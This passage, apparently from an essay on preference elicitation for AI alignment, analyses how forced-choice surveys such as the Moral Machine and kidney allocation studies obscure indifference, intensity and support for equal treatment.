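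Even if every respondent has a strict preference, so that e is zero and p gives a and b exactly, the vote share leaves out intensity, or how much each person cares. Suppose 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B. The 60 might have only a slight leaning while the 40 regard A as a grave wrong, or the 60 might regard B as a grave wrong while the 40 have only a slight leaning. If a slight leaning counts as 1 point and a grave wrong as 9, the totals are 60 points for A against 360 for B in the first case, and 540 against 40 in the second. Adding up points assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's, which many economists and philosophers doubt. Even a designer who shares their doubts would presumably want to know which case applied.

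Differences in intensity also make the distinction between a and e less clear. Someone who only slightly prefers to save the 30-year-old counts fully towards a, although in practice they barely differ from someone who does not mind. So a 70:30 vote might come from a population in which almost everyone barely cares, even if nobody is strictly indifferent. Reward models, the scoring models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, are trained on such votes and therefore lack the same information about indifference and intensity.

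Flanigan and Si point out that forced choice also loses information about each individual. Their model gives each person thresholds where preference gives way to indifference or conflict, and forced choice does not record them.

### Do near-even votes at least flag the hard cases?

One could still think vote shares are useful as a warning. On this view, a 52:48 result may not explain why people are divided, but it gives the designer a reason to be careful, whereas a 95:5 result means the case is easy.

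Much current practice relies on this idea. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) builds a benchmark of questions without a consensus answer, including moral dilemmas. Where it has voting data, it picks questions with high entropy, a measure that peaks when votes are evenly spread. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) trains language models to express less confidence where annotators disagree more. Moral psychologists have a similar convention. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, explains that researchers call a dilemma "high-conflict" when participants substantially disagree about it and "low-conflict" when almost all agree. "Conflict" here describes the group, though it is easily misread as describing each person.

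The inference is sound if respondents all weigh roughly the same considerations and differ mainly because each makes small errors in the weighing. In that case, the closer the considerations are to balancing, the closer the vote will be to even. Some evidence is consistent with this. In *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, the healthy volunteers in the comparison group took about 6.0 seconds to answer high-conflict dilemmas and 4.2 seconds to answer low-conflict ones. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found something similar when three people graded students' work. Decisions that split the graders two to one took nearly a standard deviation longer than unanimous ones.

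Those figures are averages, but a flag has to work case by case. Across individual grading decisions, the correlation between disagreement and response time was only 0.32, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five annotators whether a statement followed from a short text, contradicted it or did neither, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two between two answers. People were somewhat less sure about the contested items but still quite sure, and Riedler and colleagues conclude that a split can reflect competing, confidently held interpretations. None of the grading or text questions was moral, but it would be surprising if people held their moral views less firmly than their views on what a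 short text implies.

An even vote is an unreliable flag for moral uncertainty. If nobody cares about the outcome, as when a trolley could spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, the vote could easily come out at 50:50. A model that has learned to treat even votes as uncertainty would then hedge unnecessarily. Two firmly opposed camps can also produce an even vote, even when no individual finds the question difficult. The designer does need to be careful in that case because people disagree, but thinking more about the case would not settle the dispute.

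Missed alarms are more worrying, because nobody goes back to check the cases that looked easy. If everyone is torn between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers, but 95% save their mother when forced to choose, the vote is 95:5. A filter that flags only votes between 40:60 and 60:40 would miss this case, even though every respondent found it agonising. It would also miss the 70:30 vote in which most people had no preference.

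A near-even vote is a reasonable and easy way to choose which cases to ask more about first, but asking people directly is a better way to find out whether they experience a case as hard. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, had participants rate the difficulty of 22 sacrificial dilemmas from 0 to 7. It classed the seven dilemmas with a median rating of 1 or less as low-conflict and the other 15 as high-conflict. Such ratings measure each person's conflict directly, but in the car survey they might not separate indifference from certainty. Maria, who thinks the two outcomes equally good, would probably rate the choice between the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old as easy, and so might David, who is certain that the car must ignore their ages.

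## Self-driving car surveys with and without an equal-treatment option

Researchers have asked the public questions about self-driving cars that resemble the invented case of Maria and David. Some surveys offered only two answers, while others added equal treatment as a third. The three-answer surveys give some idea of how often people who vote for A or B would have preferred equal treatment.

### The Moral Machine

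The biggest two-answer survey is the Moral Machine, a kind of online game launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma shows a car that cannot avoid a fatal accident. In one outcome, it spares a group of one to five characters and kills another group. In the other, the groups' fates are reversed. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer, so every question is a forced choice.

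A session consists of 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve are split evenly among six features: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and number. In every dilemma, the software also randomises which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Moral Machine users chose between whole accidents, so Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each of the nine features mattered. They followed the method in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014), which estimates an average marginal component effect for each feature. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the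 others keep their usual mix of values. For age, the calculation compares how often users spared younger characters with how often they spared older ones. The other features vary at random, so over millions of decisions they favour neither age group.

The effect for age was 0.49, which is the difference between the probability of sparing younger characters and the probability of sparing older ones. When the two groups are on opposite sides, these probabilities add up to one, so users spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time and the older side about 25.5%. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list all nine effects in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, and you can convert each one to a vote share in the same way.

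| Feature | Average effect | Implied share for the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Law-abiding over jaywalking | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

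Each average effect is calculated from a vote share p as 2p − 1, the same formula as in the two-way vote. Like the vote share itself, it does not show whether people are divided or indifferent.

The users had selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. But they also proposed the three strongest preferences, including sparing the young, as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics. A German government commission had recommended in 2017 that cars make no distinction by personal features such as age, and the Moral Machine results seemed to show that the public disagreed.

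### Adding a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the two-option format had produced some of this disagreement. For their first study, they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked about one feature at a time and about how cars should be programmed, so respondents chose a policy rather than the outcome of a single crash.

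Respondents were randomly assigned to one of two conditions. After exclusions, the first had 1,129 people, who had to choose between killing group A to save group B and killing group B to save group A. The second had 1,223 people, who could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. In the first condition, 87.7% chose to save women over men. In the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

If people without a strict preference had split evenly between the two answers, half of them would have voted to save men. Only 12.3% of respondents voted that way, so at most 24.6% of the population could have had no strict preference, give or take about 4 points for sampling error. The share choosing equal treatment was four times that limit. Either people without a strict preference did not split evenly, or most of those who chose equal treatment did have a strict preference between the other two answers.

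If the 97.9% had no preference between saving women and saving men and broke the tie with unfair coins, the tie-breaking share θ must have been between 0.87 and 0.90, depending on how the remaining 2.1% would have voted. Nearly nine in ten people who did not want gender to count would then have answered "save women" when they had to choose. They might have done so out of habit or because it seemed the more respectable answer.

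Alternatively, people may see equal treatment as a separate policy and rank it above the other two. Someone might most want the car to ignore gender, next want it to save women, and least want it to save men. If forced to choose between the last two, this person truthfully votes to save women and counts towards a, the fraction who strictly prefer A to B. The coin-toss limit still holds, because it applies only to people without a strict preference between those two policies. On this account, the forced vote correctly identifies which of the two policies people dislike less, but the researcher is wrong to report it as the policy they want.

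The answers about numbers of lives favour this second account. When forced to choose, 99.6% chose to save more lives, but with the third option, 60.0% chose to save more and 39.7% chose equal treatment. If that 39.7% had no preference, θ would have to be about 0.997. It is much more plausible that nearly all of them preferred saving more people and took the third answer to mean something other than indifference. "Treat the lives equally" is also an odd phrase to apply to a large and a small group, since counting every life equally is a common reason for saving the larger one.

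For gender, both explanations remain possible. To help separate them, a researcher could ask everyone who chose equal treatment which of the other two policies would be worse, and accept "equally bad" as an answer. Whatever they said, a system that took "save women" as its label would have adopted a policy that at most 2.1% of people chose when they could choose equal treatment instead.

Bigman and Gray illustrate this with a thought experiment about race, which the Moral Machine left out. If researchers forced people to choose between black and white victims, the totals might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

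Nobody in the study answered both versions of the question, but random assignment mostly makes up for this. If 87.7% of a population would save women when forced to choose and 97.9% would choose equal treatment when allowed, at least 85.6% would give both answers, because that is the smallest possible overlap between the two groups.

The exclusions are a slightly bigger worry. Bigman and Gray removed 647 people who failed attention checks, as they had planned. One check asked respondents whether they had been able to choose equal treatment, so the people who remained might differ between conditions. If half of the original sample was in each condition, the share choosing equal treatment would still have been about 80% even if everyone excluded from the three-option condition had rejected it.

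### The word "kill"

The forced answers mentioned killing, but "treat the lives of men and women equally" did not. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this difference made the equal-treatment answer more attractive. They suggest that equal treatment could also be described as having the car indiscriminately kill children and elderly people, which sounds much worse.

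Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem, and their second study offered 843 Americans a third answer, under which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table compares the results for the three features for which Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair and the original paper report figures under all the wordings.

| Feature | Favoured side when forced | Coin-toss limit on no strict preference | Equal treatment, first wording | Equal treatment, wording with "kill" |
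|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 87.7% save women | 24.6% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 96.1% save children | 7.8% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number | 99.6% save more | 0.8% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They attribute the fall to the wording, which is plausible, though the second study also used different participants, all American and recruited through a different site. The size of a preference for equal treatment depends a lot on how the survey describes it. But support fell by only 5 points on the gender question, and even the lower figures are far above the coin-toss limits.

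Fewer respondents also chose equal treatment when they could hold a victim responsible for the danger. In the second study, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it, but 88.8% wanted the car to ignore differences in fitness and 84.7% wanted it to ignore differences in social status. A single question about whether cars should "treat people equally" would not have shown this variation.

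### Half a million sliders

The more substantial part of the reply uses unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, users who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users who wanted age to make no difference could put it in the middle. The page did not mention killing or describe the midpoint in words.

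The data cover the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, over 99% of those who saw the page. The slider results mostly matched the dilemma results. For species, number of lives, age and obeying the law, the most common position was not the midpoint, and most users leaned the same way as in the dilemmas. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers, the four features with the weakest effects in the dilemmas. The only clear mismatch was social status, where users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but then set the slider to equality.

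Awad and colleagues concede that the status result shows the value of letting people state a preference for equality. They suggest that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on. Bigman and Gray raised the same concern about race.

Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, calculated from the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that many users were reluctant to contradict themselves, and that this could explain why the age slider moved less than Bigman and Gray's results would predict. Awad and colleagues tried to address a simpler version of this worry by looking separately at users who had moved each slider, between 190,862 and 581,496 people depending on the feature, and found a similar pattern. But this check still includes anyone who moved a slider only slightly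 in order to appear consistent.

The midpoint of the age slider is also ambiguous, because Maria and David would both choose it. A slider is better than a forced choice at detecting that people favour neither side, but no better at telling indifference from a demand for equal treatment.

In both the Moral Machine's sliders and Bigman and Gray's surveys, most people do not want the car to favour women, or at least equality is the most popular single answer. The forced vote of 87.7% is the outlier. The sliders and surveys give different results on age, and neither method is good enough to settle the matter alone. Bigman and Gray's first study gave respondents a flattering description of equality, while the Moral Machine's users had just committed themselves to a series of choices.

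### What an average effect can hide

Awad and colleagues also argue that the original dilemmas gave people an indirect way to express a preference for equal treatment. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age could answer as if they could not see the characters' ages. If millions of users had done this, the average effect of age would have been zero, and age would have ranked last among the nine features.

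The argument is valid but limited. A user who always keeps the car on course spares the younger side in about half of the dilemmas, because the software decides at random which group is in the car's path. This user therefore adds nothing to the effect for age. The 2018 paper mentions staying on course as a simple rule that users could adopt, but few seem to have done so. Staying on course had an effect of only 0.06, so if everybody else was evenly balanced between staying and swerving, about 6% of users followed the rule.

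A zero average effect does not show that users ignore age. If half of them always spare the younger side and the other half always spare the older side, their individual effects are +1 and −1, and the average is still zero. Divided opinion would therefore give the same result as a universal demand that age be ignored, and so would a population that found every such choice too hard and guessed.

Small nonzero effects are equally ambiguous. The 0.12 for gender could come from a population in which 12% always save women and 88% ignore gender, one in which 56% always save women and 44% always save men, or one in which everybody slightly prefers to save women but other features usually outweigh that preference.

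Effects can even cancel within a single person. Suppose a user spares children when everyone is crossing legally, but spares the elderly when the children are jaywalking. If the two situations are equally common, the average effect of age for this user is zero, although age influences every decision. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns generally that an average effect close to zero implies only a weak marginal effect. The feature may still strongly influence people's choices.

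The Moral Machine data provide some evidence against large opposing camps. Awad and colleagues took the 492,921 users who answered a demographic survey and divided them by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. In every subgroup, the average preference had the same direction as in the whole sample. For example, both men and women tended to spare women. If there were two hostile camps on gender, the split between them would not follow any of these six characteristics.

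The individual records could help show whether an effect of 0.12 reflects firm, opposing preferences or widespread indifference, which the published average cannot do. Each session has two dilemmas that focus on gender. A user who always saves women, or always saves men, makes the same choice both times, while a user who ignores gender will save women in one dilemma and men in the other about half the time. The proportion of these mixed answers would therefore help to distinguish the two explanations, but it would not reveal why a user ignored gender.

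### Can the average contradict the majority?

Political scientists use the same method to study how voters choose between candidates, and often read a positive effect for a feature as a sign that most voters prefer it. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) prove that the effect can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, even when every respondent is perfectly rational.

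Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 people judging self-driving car dilemmas always spare the younger side, while the other 60 spare the side with more people, or the older side when the numbers are equal. Also suppose that the numbers are equal in half of the dilemmas and differ at random in the rest.

When the numbers are equal, the 60 always choose the older side. When the numbers differ, they choose the larger group, which is the younger one half of the time. Overall they spare the younger side in 25% of dilemmas and the older side in 75%, so their effect for age is −0.5. The effect for the other 40 is +1. The average is

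0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1.

Sixty percent of these people would save the older person if nothing else differed, even though the positive result suggests that the public favours the young. The other 40% have more influence on the average because age always decides their answers.

This is a defect if the researcher wants to know what the majority prefers. It is useful for other purposes, because the average contains some information about how strongly people hold their preferences, which a simple vote on one feature leaves out. But the average combines how many people hold a preference with how often that preference outweighs everything else, and researchers cannot separate the two from the average alone.

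Abramson and colleagues also show how to calculate bounds on the share of respondents who prefer a feature. For the Moral Machine, a cruder bound follows from the fact that no individual's effect can be greater than 1. If each user counts once, an average of 0.49 guarantees only that at least 49% of users leaned towards the young. The other 51% could have leaned slightly towards the old. Of the nine effects, only those for species and number of lives are large enough to guarantee a majority in this way.

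In Bigman and Gray's forced condition, 96.1% chose to save children over elderly people when age was the only difference, which removes most of the doubt about whether the average effect had reversed the majority's preference. When gender was the only difference, 87.7% chose to save women, but the Moral Machine's effect of 0.12 means that women won only about 56% of the votes in its more complicated accidents. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions were different, but the drop is what we would expect if many people lean slightly towards saving women and drop that preference as soon as something else is at stake. A car programmed always to save women would apply the preference even in the cases where those people would drop it.

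### When the third option names a rule

An answer such as "treat them equally" does not specify what the car will do. In the study cited above for its account of impartiality, Paulo and colleagues replaced it with specific rules. They recruited 102 people in November 2023 and gave each of them nine scenarios. Each scenario offered a choice between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. Each pair appeared three times, once each with inaction, random choice and alternation as the third answer. The alternation option stated that the car would run people over and kill them, which addressed the complaint that the third answer concealed the deaths.

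Overall, participants chose the impartial option 68.08% of the time. Its popularity depended both on the rule and on the people in danger.

| What varied | Version | Chose the impartial option |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Inaction | 76.14% |
| Rule | Random choice | 66.99% |
| Rule | Alternation | 61.11% |
| People in danger | Man or woman | 89.54% |
| People in danger | Doctor or homeless person | 73.53% |
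| People in danger | Child or elderly person | 41.17% |

The same people answered every version, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap between inaction and alternation. In at least 15% of cases, a participant who accepted inaction chose a particular victim when offered alternation instead. Some of these participants may well have wanted impartiality but disliked the only impartial rule on offer. Like respondents to a forced choice, they would have had no answer that matched their view. But some people who chose inaction may have cared little about impartiality. Paulo and colleagues suggest that inaction is attractive because it involves no deliberate decision to kill.

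Two studies from 2021 found support for randomness. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, in *Autonomous Systems in Ethical Dilemmas*, found that participants preferred randomised outcomes whether their decisions were hypothetical or had real stakes, according to Paulo and colleagues. De Freitas and Cikara reached a similar conclusion in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*. The 2025 results are consistent with these findings, since two thirds of answers favoured random choice over naming a victim.

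The result for age is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Only 41.17% of answers were impartial between the child and the elderly person, and the other 58.83% favored saving the child. Bigman and Gray had found 77.3% and 61.1% support for equal treatment. With 102 participants, sampling error might account for around 10 points, but the gap is about 20 points even with the lower figure. Paulo and colleagues think the results may differ because their participants had to accept a particular rule, while Bigman and Gray's could interpret "equally" however they liked.

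If that is right, some people who support ignoring age support a principle whose consequences they dislike. A respondent may sincerely agree that children and elderly people deserve equal treatment, but object to a car that alternates between killing one and killing the other. Neither answer should be treated as the respondent's one real view. A regulator who wants to know whether the public would accept a particular rule should probably give more weight to the survey that described it, although 102 people is a small sample on which to base a law.

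Support for treating men and women equally was steadier, at 97.9%, 92.6% and 89.54% across the three surveys, despite large changes in wording. The case against programming cars to favour women is therefore quite strong, but the public's view on favouring children remains uncertain.

### Indifference or objection

Even if a large majority chooses equal treatment, they might not be people like David. A respondent who doesn't mind whether a car saves men or women may tick "treat them equally" because it sounds fair and they lose nothing by choosing it.

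In their third study, Bigman and Gray came close to asking how many people would object to a car that broke the rule. They asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided using only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features, including age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

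This was itself a forced choice, and 10.1% voted for the second car, which used personal features. If people who didn't mind which car was allowed were equally likely to pick either one, they might have made up as much as 20.2% of respondents. The second car also combined several policies that people may view differently, so someone who wanted children to have priority but found a preference for rich pedestrians repugnant could not vote for one without the other. In the second study, 38.8% had chosen to save the young over the elderly, far more than the 10.1% who voted for the second car. The samples differed, but many people probably rejected that car because it used gender or status and would have accepted some use of age.

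De Freitas and Cikara measured something closer to the difference between Maria and David. According to Paulo and colleagues' summary of the study, participants felt more moral outrage at cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group deliberately than at cars that chose whom to kill at random. Participants objected even when the car killed a group they did not favour, so they could prefer one group and still reject a rule based on that preference. A forced vote would record their preference but not their objection to the rule.

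## Kidney allocation surveys that let people decline to choose

McElfresh and colleagues give an invented example in which 16 stakeholders vote between X and Y. X wins by 10 to 6 when everyone has to choose. When stakeholders can say they are undecided, 7 do so, and Y leads by 5 to 4 among the rest. Two standard ways of handling undecided answers both reverse the forced result here. Y wins if an analyst ignores the 7, and it wins by 8.5 to 7.5 if each of them counts as half a vote for each option.

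To see how real people behave, they ran two surveys about who should receive a donated kidney.

### Fifteen questions with and without a coin

In Study 1, participants read about two hypothetical patients who needed the only available kidney, and knew that the patient who didn't get it would probably die within a year. They saw each patient's age, number of child dependents and number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. Everyone answered the same 15 questions, but 60 people had to pick a patient, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

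On all 15 questions, the same patient got more votes in both groups, so the reversal in McElfresh and colleagues' invented example never happened in their real survey. The sizes of the majorities did differ between the groups.

| Group and method of counting | Majority patient | Minority patient | Share for majority patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Coin allowed, 275 coin answers dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
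| Coin allowed, coin answers count as half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

If undecided people would have voted like everybody else, dropping them would give the same share as the forced vote. If they would have chosen at random, splitting each of their votes equally between the two options would give that share. Dropping them gives a share 5 points higher than the forced vote, and splitting their votes gives one 6 points lower. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions (p < 0.01), but their test treats one person's 15 answers as if they came from 15 people, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

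In the equation p = a + θe, a is 62.5% here, e is 29.6% and the forced share p is 83.4%, so θ is about 0.71. Undecided people who had to choose would therefore have favoured the majority patient by about 71 to 29, provided that the two groups were comparable and nobody with a firm preference chose the coin. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error for θ would run from about 0.61 to 0.81.

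McElfresh and colleagues use this result to reject the common assumption that people are undecided only between roughly equivalent options. This goes a little too far, because someone who sees a slight advantage for one patient may choose a coin flip when it is offered and pick that patient when it isn't. Such people consider the patients roughly equivalent, but their choices would still push θ well above a half. Study 1 shows that undecided people do not break ties evenly, but it does not show why they were undecided.

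The average also hides a lot of variation between questions. These are four of the 15.

| Forced vote | Majority patient, with coin allowed | Minority patient, with coin allowed | Coin | Implied θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 to 6 | 22 | 5 | 35 | 0.97 |
| 55 to 5 | 29 | 4 | 29 | 0.96 |
| 38 to 22 | 31 | 5 | 26 | 0.32 |
| 43 to 17 | 41 | 12 | 9 | 0.38 |

(The paper prints 2 coin answers for the question in the third row, but the group size and the overall total both imply 26.) With about 60 people in each group, the estimates for single questions are rough. The two below a half could be due to chance, though the two near 1 are harder to attribute to it.

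The first row shows that looking for near-even votes can miss hard cases. The vote was 54 to 6, which makes the question look easy, but it was the only question on which most people wanted a coin flip. Across all 15 questions, the correlation between the size of the forced majority and the number of coin answers is zero. On seven of them, the share of people who chose the coin exceeded the fair-coin limit, which is twice the losing side's share.

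### Three drinks or four

McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that A has 3 drinks a week and B has 4. People who have to choose overwhelmingly give the kidney to A, but most would rather flip a coin when that is an option. McElfresh and colleagues argue that forced choice could therefore bias the data against B, and against heavier drinkers generally, before anybody trains a system on it.

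On the question with the 54 to 6 vote, a system trained on the majority label would always give the kidney to the patient the majority chose. If a hospital picked one of the 62 respondents at random and followed their answer, tossing a coin if they had asked for one, the other patient would get the kidney about 36% of the time.

Forced choice would let a difference of one drink decide between every such pair of patients, always against the one who drinks more, even though most respondents think the difference is too small to settle the matter. This is a problem even if, as a defender of forced choice might reply, one drink fewer is still a reason, however small, and someone has to get the kidney.

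It is less clear why people wanted the coin. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) reused 14 of the pairs from Study 1 in *Who Gets the Kidney?* and noted that nine differed in only one feature. In those nine, respondents did not have to weigh, say, age against dependents. A respondent may think that one drink is too small a difference to matter, or that drinking should not count at all. Raising B's drinks from 4 a week to 30 would distinguish these views, because only a respondent with the first view would start to favour the lighter drinker.

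"Flip a coin" is a specific policy, like the lottery in the self-driving car surveys. Some people may choose it because they consider a lottery fair, and McElfresh and colleagues suggest that others use it to avoid a difficult decision or personal responsibility for one. People who would rather leave the choice to a doctor, or who want to know more about the patients, have no suitable option.

### Five models of indecision

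To investigate why people decline to choose, McElfresh and colleagues turned several theories from psychology and economics into formulas. In each formula, a person gives patients A and B scores, u(A) and u(B), and a threshold, λ, determines when the person is undecided.

Suppose someone gives A 6 points for age and 1 for drinking, and B 2 for age and 3 for drinking, for totals of 7 and 5. With a suitable threshold, any of the five models would explain why this person flips a coin. The last column applies the small-improvement test by raising A's age score by 2 points.

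| Model | The person is undecided when | Threshold in the example | If A's total rises to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | u(A) and u(B) differ by λ or less | 3 | Chooses A |
| Large difference | u(A) and u(B) differ by λ or more | 1 | Still undecided |
| Both poor | max{u(A), u(B)} ≤ λ | 8 | Chooses A |
| Both good | min{u(A), u(B)} ≥ λ | 4 | Still undecided |
| Neither better on every feature | M(A, B) ≤ λ and M(B, A) ≤ λ | 0 | Still undecided |

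In the last row, M(A, B) is A's advantage over B on the feature where A does worst relative to B. In the example, M(A, B) is −2 because A trails B by 2 points on drinking. M(B, A) is −4.

The small-difference model comes closest to ordinary indifference. McElfresh and colleagues associate it with Chang's idea of parity, but it seems to better describe the person who cannot notice a difference of less than 1 point, because a big enough improvement always settles the choice. The both-poor model draws on research about shoppers who buy nothing when no product is good enough, and the both-good model on research about people who avoid choosing between two attractive options because the choice is upsetting. The large-difference model has no such theory behind it, and McElfresh and colleagues call it counter-intuitive and include it for completeness.

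The fifth model is meant to capture conflict, but it is crude because it uses only the feature on which a patient compares worst. Being 40 years younger, for example, doesn't make up for an extra drink. People who feel torn might still weigh one feature against another, and this model would describe them badly.

Real answers vary, so McElfresh and colleagues add random error to the score of each possible response. In the small-difference model, if d is u(A) − u(B), the probability of choosing the coin is

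e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d).

With a difference of 2 and a threshold of 3, the person flips a coin 73% of the time, chooses A 27% of the time and almost never chooses B.

The models also need an account of what this person does when there is no coin. McElfresh and colleagues propose two stages. First, the person arrives at an answer as usual and gives it if it is A or B. If the answer is "undecided", then with probability q they reconsider until they reach A or B, and otherwise they pick one at random. Their chance of choosing A after being undecided is therefore

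q × P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) + (1 − q) / 2,

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each patient when the coin is available. When q is 0, this is the same as counting half-votes. When q is 1, it is the same as dropping the undecided answers. The person in the example would choose A 63% of the time if they always picked at random when undecided, and 98% of the time if they always reconsidered.

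The 71:29 split from Study 1 cannot determine q. It would result if 54% of undecided people reconsidered and then split like the decided ones, with the rest picking at random. It would also result if 42% reconsidered and all of them chose the patient the majority favored, with the rest again picking at random.

### Which model fits people best?

For Study 2, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people 40 comparisons each, with the coin available, and gave the same sequences to another 132 people without the coin. Ages, dependents and drinks varied at random. In the first group, 106 people used the coin at least once, and the analysis excludes the other 26. A program used 20 of each person's answers to estimate their threshold and the weight they put on each feature, then used those estimates to predict the other 20. The table counts the people for whom each model predicted best.

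| Model | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both poor | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| Neither better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard model without indecision | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

No single explanation of indecision fit everyone best. Small difference did best of the five when participants could choose to flip a coin, but one of the other four was the best fit for 41 people. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that some people, but not all, are undecided only when the patients are nearly equivalent.

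The conclusion is plausible, but these counts are weak evidence for it. Twenty answers per person are very few to estimate three weights and a threshold, especially since someone who flips a coin a quarter of the time supplies only five coin flips. The models' scores were also close. With the coin available, their typical scores were equivalent to giving a person's actual answer a probability of 39% to 44%, compared with 33% for random guessing. With margins this small, a different set of 20 questions could easily have changed which model came first for many people. A flexible model can also go badly wrong with so little data. The neural network typically assigned a probability of about 96% to answers it was trained on and about 32% to new ones.

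When McElfresh and colleagues trained models on the pooled answers of 100 people, a mixture of two indecision models predicted new answers no better than the small-difference model alone.

The small-difference and large-difference models differ only in when a person would want to flip a coin. If people always reconsider when they cannot flip one, both models predict the same choices in the forced group. The two models had the same median fit in that group, and each fit best for a similar number of people. The forced answers therefore could not show whether people had more trouble with close calls or with lopsided ones.

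Both difference models beat the standard one in the forced group, which McElfresh and colleagues take as a sign that they describe people's decisions more accurately even when indecision is not an option. But the better fit may come from how the models scale scores. The program restricted each feature weight to between −1 and 1, and both difference models double the gap between the two patients' scores, so they can represent more decisive people than the standard model can. The both-poor and both-good models don't double the gap, and they fit the forced answers about as well as the standard model did.

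Surprisingly, large difference was the best model for 11 people who could use the coin. Some of this may be chance, but a person who objects to ranking patients by age might be most likely to flip the coin when one patient is 25 and the other is 70. McElfresh and colleagues did not ask participants why they flipped, so we cannot confirm this from the data.

### People who change their answers

Another approach is to check whether people choose consistently. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to allocate kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. They repeated six of the pairs without the participants' knowledge, choosing three to be easy and three to be contested, and shuffled the positions of the patients and the order of the features. Participants did not have the option of flipping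 a coin.

Stability is the share of repeats on which a person gave their own more frequent answer, so it can range from 50% to 100%. The main results come from the second study, in which 52 people saw each repeated pair up to 20 times. Average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the contested pairs.

In one contested pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited 3 years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. A received 52.9% of the answers, which on its own could mean that everyone was choosing at random. But people who answered 20 times by tossing a fair coin would have an average stability of about 59%, and participants averaged 86.4%. A person tossing a coin would have a nearly 90% chance of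 scoring below 70%, but only 8 participants, or about 15%, did. Most of the near-even split came from people who kept giving the same answer and disagreed with each other.

Carelessness does not explain much of the remaining inconsistency. If people clicked the wrong patient as often on contested pairs as on easy ones, slips would account for about 1% of answers, not 12% to 14%. Participants also had to confirm every choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the inconsistency either, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the contested pairs did.

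On contested pairs, people also took longer to give their less frequent answer (a median of 8 seconds) than their more frequent one (6 seconds). Someone who does not care which patient gets the kidney has little reason to take longer, so this counts slightly against indifference. But people may also slow down when they are looking for a small difference between the patients.

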